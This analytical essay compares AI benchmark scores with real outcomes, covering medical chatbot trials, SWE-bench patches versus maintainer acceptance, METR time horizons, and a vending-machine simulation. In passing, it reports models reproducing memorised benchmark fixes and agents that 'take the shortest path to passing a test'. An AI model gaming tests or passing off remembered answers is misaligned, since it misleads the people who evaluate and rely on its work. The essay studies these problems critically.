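The clinicians' records did improve. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. One explanation for the lack of a clear improvement in patients' outcomes is that most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and they estimate that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes such as hospitalisation would take more than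 100,000 patients. Another explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, but its estimate, which ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, makes a large short-term benefit unlikely.

Experts considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases and partly in 57%.

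### What training and workflow contribute

AI Consult reads the whole record, so a clinician using it does not have to decide what to ask. The clinician also has the training to question the answer. The British participants had neither advantage. Because the two studies measured different outcomes, comparing them cannot show how much each advantage contributed to the contrast, but other experiments suggest that both matter.

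Medical training may not be enough for people to benefit from a chatbot. In the pilot trial *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, teams of students handled simulated emergencies, some with a chatbot they could use as they liked. The chatbot did not make their decisions faster or more accurate. In three of 18 scenarios, every team that had it chose a wrong answer.

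Qualified physicians do better, though they also accept bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly alone and 82.6% with a model's help. They were more likely to follow the model when it gave a supporting source, whether it was right or wrong. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time without a source and 77% of the time with one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a source but only 35% with one. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke decisions, reports that treatment accuracy rose from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists, while expert specialists showed no significant gain.

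Putting software into a hospital's routine doesn't guarantee a benefit either. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

In another design, the AI system interviews the patient, so the patient doesn't need to know which symptoms matter. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's system AMIE took medical histories from patients at a primary care clinic and discussed possible diagnoses with them. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians watching never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to up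 to six conversations. By the rule of three, 98 conversations without a safety stop are compatible with a true stop rate as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that supervised interviews are feasible but not that patients fare better with them.

### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Bean's participants used models that are more than two years old. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers replies that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Zhou's experiment offers some indirect support for this, since GPT-5.2 also did worse with people than with most general-purpose simulators.

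Better medical knowledge alone could not have helped Bean's participants much at naming conditions, because the models on their own already named a relevant one in 95% of cases. If that figure rose to 100% and the participants' success rate rose in proportion, it would go from 34.5% to about 36%. To help more, a newer model would have to ask better questions or make its advice easier to follow. AMIE's interviews suggest this is possible, but exam scores can't show whether a public chatbot does it. The models have more room to improve at choosing the level of care, where, also alone, they were right only 56% of the time.

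A randomised trial in China could provide more direct evidence. Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* lists 6,360 participants, who use either a language model or a search engine. According to Syfrah, the language model is DeepSeek, and participants answer before and after using their assigned tool. The researchers can therefore measure how often each tool corrects a mistake and how often it leads someone to abandon a right answer. They also tested four models and 33 physicians on the same 48 cases, although those models are also older than today's best.

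## Software: passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

Programmers can find out within minutes whether a change to their code passes its automatic tests, which makes software one of the easiest kinds of paid work to benchmark and to train AI on. On most projects, though, another person must also approve the change, and that person looks at more than the test results.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

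SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns past work on 12 open-source Python projects into tasks for AI models. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature on the code-hosting site GitHub. Someone has already resolved the issue by submitting a pull request (a proposed change to the code), which the project's maintainers merged, or added to the project. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch.

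OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark grades each patch with two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which catches patches that break something else. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

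Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were too vague to solve, and some had tests that rejected good patches. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to each task, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%.

### What maintainers thought of passing patches

In March 2026, METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, which compares the automatic grades with human ones. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing framework pytest. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

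The main analysis uses the 265 patches that had passed the tests, and assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that failed. METR checked this assumption with the other 31 patches, which had failed the tests and covered 27 issues. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of these issues.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as usual, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. The projects' usual automatic checks could not run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. A good pull request normally includes some tests, but METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which made the review more lenient than usual towards the models.

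Maintainers can disagree about whether a patch is good enough. To measure this, METR included 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that figure as the best result anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted acceptance = share of tasks with a patch that maintainers would merge / 0.68.

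A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The automatic scores need no such adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests. On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the automatic score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These two gaps imply the following averages for the five models:

| Measure | Share of tasks | Share of passing patches |
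|---|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 57.6% | 100% |
| Maintainers would merge it, raw | 22.7% | 39% |
| Maintainers would merge it, adjusted | 33.4% | 58% |

According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. The last column is an estimate of *a*, the share of passing results that people accept, which could not be calculated from the transport formula.

The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, so the 68% baseline has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars leave out. The gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true baseline were 55% and grow to about 30 if it were 81%. Some reviewers may also have recognised human patches already in their projects, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse.

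METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores were still about half of their automatic scores, so fussiness about finishing touches cannot explain the whole gap. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so nobody can tell whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

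Reviewers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- The code was of poor quality, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- The patch broke other code.
- The patch did not properly fix the issue.

Tests are supposed to catch the last two problems, but not the first. Some of the gap therefore comes from tests that check less than they are meant to.

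The reasons for rejection also show differences between models that don't appear in the test scores. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks and GPT-5 on 61, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than Anthropic's models. Acceptance barely improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, although many patches that would previously have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality.

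METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models, and its newest model is now more than a year old.

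A rejected patch may still save a developer most of the work. METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two other projects. Its patches passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 patches and found none ready to merge. Four of them had passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one. The original tasks had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. These are rough estimates by people who had not written the original code.

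### Whether the gap is growing

If automatic scores rise faster than acceptance, forecasters who extrapolate from the scores will expect useful coding agents too soon. METR found that the automatic score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance (standard error 5.5). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 20 points, so the true difference could be zero.

This result also depends on which data METR includes. When METR used only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). In the scikit-learn data, the gap was shrinking. METR calls its evidence on the trend weak. Its estimate of the size of the gap, 24.2 points, is more precise, with a standard error of 2.7.

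Judging by METR's figures, both measures were rising quickly, the automatic score by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. The benchmark was therefore reasonable evidence that coding agents were improving fast, but a score of 60% did not mean that they could resolve 60% of issues without help.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

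The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation. One task, from the code checker pylint, is based on a request for diagrams to show type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Other tests check for unrequested features. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three bugs.

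The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a model struggled with them, and amounts to about 82 of the full 500 tasks, or 16%. This is far more than METR's check of 31 failed patches would suggest. Flawed tests could make the gap between automatic scores and acceptance look too large, because METR counted every failing patch as a rejection. If all the models' patches for those tasks had failed unfairly, and maintainers would have accepted them as often as the passing ones, adjusted acceptance would rise by about 9 points, still leaving a gap of about 15 points.

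OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini reproduced one fix, including the lines it changed, when given only the task's identifying number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one, GPT-5.2 mentioned a setting that the tests required and the project had added in a later version.

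Remembering a published fix doesn't help a model with a company's private code or with a bug that nobody has fixed. A remembered fix would probably satisfy a maintainer as well as pass the tests, so the acceptance rates in METR's study may overstate how often maintainers would accept a model's fixes for new issues.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must pass at least a third of the broken ones, and it is hard to know what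 those passes mean.

Human graders avoid some of these problems but cost much more. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The projects range from web apps to architecture and animation, so the low scores reflect harder and more varied work as well as stricter grading. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

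### Whether AI makes developers faster

Developers can use a flawed patch as a starting point, so acceptance rates alone do not measure how useful AI is to them. In early 2025, METR tested this usefulness with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers did not notice the slowdown, and overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points on average.

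The slowdown surprised many experts because the best models at the time could complete roughly half of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later suggested that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers might partly explain the slowdown. These developers knew their projects well, and a patch that needs checking and rewriting saves little time for someone who could have written it quickly.

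METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, warn that its results are unreliable. The raw estimates that METR published were:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
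| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero. A more serious problem is that AI had become useful enough to distort the experiment. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without.

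A trial will underestimate how much time AI saves if developers keep out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 9.5 hours each and the other three to 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69.5, a saving of about 30%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks in the trial.

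Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much the benefits varied. The average saving was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. This supports METR's explanation, since those were the tasks developers held back. The largest estimated speedup for any developer was 25%, although the highest of 57 noisy estimates is probably partly luck.

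Surveys can include people who would refuse to work without AI, but they rely on respondents' estimates. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value.

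METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a design that avoids both kinds of selection. Everyone worked for eight hours on the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from a newer model, not from AI as a whole. The task's goal is also unusually clear, because anyone can measure a program's running time.

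### From more code to finished software

GitHub records cover agents' pull requests in ordinary use, where people choose the tasks and can ask for revisions. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding that maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human ones from the same authors and projects, so less experienced users or stricter projects do not explain the difference. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) divides projects' histories into quarters and finds that agents' pull requests had their highest merge rate, 68.2%, in the third.

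Merge rates are an imperfect measure of quality too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which reports a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, concludes that the outcomes reflect both the agent's failures and the project's way of working. A maintainer may reject good code because someone else has already fixed the problem, or merge an agent's code only after rewriting part of it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a merge was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

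For a company, the more important question is whether it finishes more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all, using data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, the lines of code they added rose by 30% and their pull requests by 23%. The number of issues and projects they completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The comparison assumes that the firms would otherwise have followed similar trends.

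Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and has time to review 110. If agents raise that to 123 changes, the team can finish only 110, so writing 23% more changes produces only 10% more finished work. If the agents' code also takes longer to review, the gain could disappear.

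MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports larger effects that shrink in the same way: AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, with no matching increase in downloads or user reviews. A benchmark that counts working patches measures coding, the early stage where AI has helped most.

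AI may also speed up review. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library, now involve AI. Over the past year, these pull requests have improved from plainly wrong to roughly right, although many agents still take the shortest path to passing a test. De Icaza runs AI reviewers on each pull request before reading it closely, and finds that they catch design flaws that would take hours to trace by hand. If this one maintainer's experience is typical, the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton measured up to March 2026 may already be easing.

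## Long research tasks: benchmark time horizons and work inside AI companies

Forecasters want to know when AI systems will manage research projects that take days or months. Many of them rely on METR's time horizon, a measure based on tasks that a program can score. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often its agents finish research tasks inside the company. These figures allow a rough comparison between the benchmark and real work.

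### What a time horizon measures

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds, and the longest takes 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the model must write a program that converts data files from one format to another, and must infer the conversion rules from examples alone.

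Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks. The researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours would give two hours. Each model then made about eight attempts at each task, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50% whatever the value of β.

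By this measure, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

In a later note on the measure's limits, METR explains that the horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace half the time, not how long the model can work by itself, as people often assume. METR adds that a model that succeeds usually finishes much faster than a person. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

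### Why the required success rate matters

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. To see how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to be reliable, suppose that every minute's worth of work carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake. Then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h), and the horizon at success rate q is h × log₂(1/q).

The 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth (0.0145) of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of just over three hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of less than nine minutes.

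In the real data the first drop is larger. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and METR's curve differs from the constant-risk one as follows:

| Task length | Success with constant risk | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 88% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 64% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
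| Twice the horizon | 25% | 36% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 12% |

METR's curve is flatter, probably because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for a model. An agent will fail some short tasks that are hard for it and complete some very long ones that are easy.

Assuming a constant risk of failure also means treating mistakes as final, but agents can notice and correct some of them. Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts by two models and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for the newer o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

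An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length might have an even chance on each one, or it might always complete half of them and never complete the rest. A second attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 75% in the first case but leaves it at 50% in the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the more general point that horizon curves alone cannot show how the risk of failure changes during a task, but repeated runs of the same task can. It applies this idea to METR's records of individual runs, about 41,600 in one release and 24,000 in another. The analysis assumes, among other things, that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, which the data cannot confirm.

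Even the choice of curve can be hard to settle. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both an exponential curve and METR's curve to results on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave almost the same ranking of models and time horizons of similar length.

There is no usable estimate of time horizons at very high reliability. Extending the curve in the table would put the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, but METR says that fitting a 99% horizon requires about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. The rule of three gives the same number for a failure rate below 1%. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, because if 2% were broken, no model could reach 99% and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

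### Messy tasks and people who know the code

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, resources are limited or the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance rose at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

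That is good evidence that the trend extends beyond the tidiest problems, but the tasks cover only part of the range of messiness. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the average task has 3.2 of the 16 factors and that none has more than eight. A company whose projects have ten or twelve therefore can't get an estimate by reweighting METR's results.

Time horizons also depend heavily on whose work is timed. METR tested agents on a small set of its own pull requests and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix an issue. The agents did about as well as METR's curve predicts from the contractors' times, and worse than it predicts from the maintainers' times. Most of METR's benchmark times come from people who, like the contractors, were new to the project. A benchmark horizon of two hours could therefore correspond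 to 7 to 24 minutes of work for an employee who knows the code.

Time horizons can be much shorter outside software. METR estimates that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### How firm the trend is

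Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and fitted

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t),

where α is the model's ability and f can be any smooth curve that never falls. METR's version is the special case in which f is a straight line. Their curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's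 did.

Part of the rise on METR's chart between 2 and 30 minutes may have required little improvement in the models, which illustrates the complaint that there is no good scale for measuring capability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, because that growth is a pattern in the results, not an assumption of the method.

Errors in the human times also have little effect on the doubling time. It changed by less than 10% in every variation of *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for uncertain human times. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias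 the trend.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend in January 2026 to predict that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra already considered this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which had appeared two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the new model. Cotra did not take the exact figure literally, but the forecast was too low, whereas sceptics of extrapolation usually expect such forecasts to be too high.

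AI may be improving faster on METR's automatically graded tasks than on other tasks, even if the trend is steady. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Work in both fields is easy to check and to train on, and METR's tasks are too.

Extrapolating to projects of a year or more is also hard because it is unclear what a time horizon that long would mean. METR's original tasks are all self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. METR also points to a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project in which changing one uncertain number, which sets how fast the doublings speed up, can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer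 from 2028 to 2050.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and abilities that could speed up AI research. According to the rest of the title, these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. The article puts the pace on the earlier chart at one doubling every four months, compared with an average of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

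Models did worse where the work depended on judgement. In one task they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments and performed worse than people.

Neither task offers quick, automatic feedback, so the results fit the view that models are best at tasks that a program can check, but they don't establish it. METR specialises in designing evaluations, and its staff may have set a standard that most outside programmers would also miss. The evaluation task is evidence about the level of ability but provides little evidence about the trend, because a result of zero doesn't show whether this year's models came closer than last year's.

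METR also examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, and Newsroom America describes the finding as a possible doubling of the pace. Outsiders can do little to check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

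### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

These two figures allow a rough check on METR's trend. If success falls with task length as in METR's curve, with β at 0.86, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length means that the 50% horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling every four months. If the risk of failure is instead constant throughout a task, the horizon grew only 1.9-fold, doubling every seven to eight months. Two data points are too few to show which curve fits better, but both doubling times are close to those METR has found on its benchmark.

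Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed on 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. A team's success rate could therefore be far from the 46% average, depending on its mix of tasks.

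This pattern is not simply a split between checkable and uncheckable work, because people can run and time inference code. One possible reason is that such code has to fit into a large existing system and satisfy colleagues, as did the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests but that maintainers would have rejected.

OpenAI's figures cover only tasks that people handed to agents, so they are too high for research tasks in general if researchers kept the hardest ones for themselves. Researchers will probably also give agents harder work as they see them improve, which would make the measured success rate rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

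### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that figures from OpenAI and Google show that the benchmark trend is badly misleading. Naam compares each company's internal 80% horizon with the horizon METR's benchmark would suggest for a matching model. The benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's.

Naam estimated the benchmark side of the comparison by extrapolating from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index to METR's scale, rather than using direct measurements of these models. The extrapolation extends into the range where METR's older tasks had become too easy to separate the best models, so the ratio of 33 is very uncertain even before considering the internal data. Naam also gives a ratio of 133 for OpenAI, but 33 is fairer because the higher ratio uses an estimate of 26.7 hours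 for the best models on 1 September instead of a matching model.

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents. If the ratio of 33 is also relative to this 12-minute horizon, the corresponding benchmark estimate is about 6.6 hours.

The gap looks smaller at 50% success. Benchmark horizons are four to six times longer at 50% than at 80%, so 6.6 hours becomes 26 to 40 hours. Agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks probably have a 50% horizon of two to three hours. On these rough figures, the benchmark horizon is about 9 to 20 times as long as the internal one. The gap is still large, but a good part of the headline number comes from the choice of success rate.

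The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, a problem critics have raised with Naam. An agent with a constant risk of failure and a 50% horizon of two hours on possible tasks has an 80% horizon of 39 minutes on those tasks. If 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible, perhaps because the idea behind the experiment doesn't work, it must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then drops to between 10 and 11 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops only to 92 minutes. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be zero for any agent.

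METR's benchmark contains few hopeless tasks, because a person has completed most of the tasks in it. A research company probably has more. But it isn't clear that the comparison should exclude all of them, since a good researcher would often recognise a hopeless task and report it.

The gap may also come partly from whose time is counted, since METR mostly timed outsiders. On a small set of METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's times are for its own researchers, who know their code, adjusting for that difference would reduce a ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7, though the difference could be smaller or larger elsewhere. A manager deciding what to delegate would need the employees' times in any case, because the agent might save those employees' hours.

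Naam's practical warning is therefore better supported than the multiple. An 80% benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean that a company can expect AI to finish most tasks of that length. OpenAI's own agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received. There is weaker support for the claim that real ability is also growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend. Naam finds slow growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October, but that is the measure most easily distorted by impossible tasks and by researchers handing over harder work. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, which fits the benchmark trend much better.

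A company could measure the gap by giving a random sample of its research tasks to an agent, to its own staff and to outsiders. The staff's failures would show how many tasks were impossible, and comparing the staff's times with the outsiders' would show how much of the gap comes from knowing the project. Such a study would be expensive, because people would spend many hours on work that an agent might already have done.

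## A shop run by an AI model, simulated and real

Running a small shop is also a long task, but success seems easier to judge than in research because anyone can count the money at the end. In February 2025 the start-up Andon Labs published a simulation in which AI models run a vending machine business. By the end of March the company was helping Anthropic's model Claude run a real shop.

### The simulated vending machine

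*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a model $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and charges it a fee of $2 a day. The model can search the web, email suppliers, check its stock and balance, and keep notes. A second program stands in for a human helper who fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

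GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using web data about real wholesalers. The customers are only a formula. For each product, GPT-4o picks a normal price, normal daily sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Sales on a given day are then roughly

normal sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − normal price) / normal price),

with adjustments for the weekday, the season, the weather, the variety of products and chance. If the elasticity is −2, charging 10% more than the normal price cuts sales by 20%.

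The score is the model's net worth at the end, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at the price it paid. Each model had five runs, and one person played once, for five hours:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
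| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Four of the nine models tested finished, on average, with less than the $500 they started with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet easily beat the human on average, but its net worth grew in only three of its five runs, and in at least one it sold nothing. With so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. An owner with one machine gets only one run, so the average is also of limited use to them.

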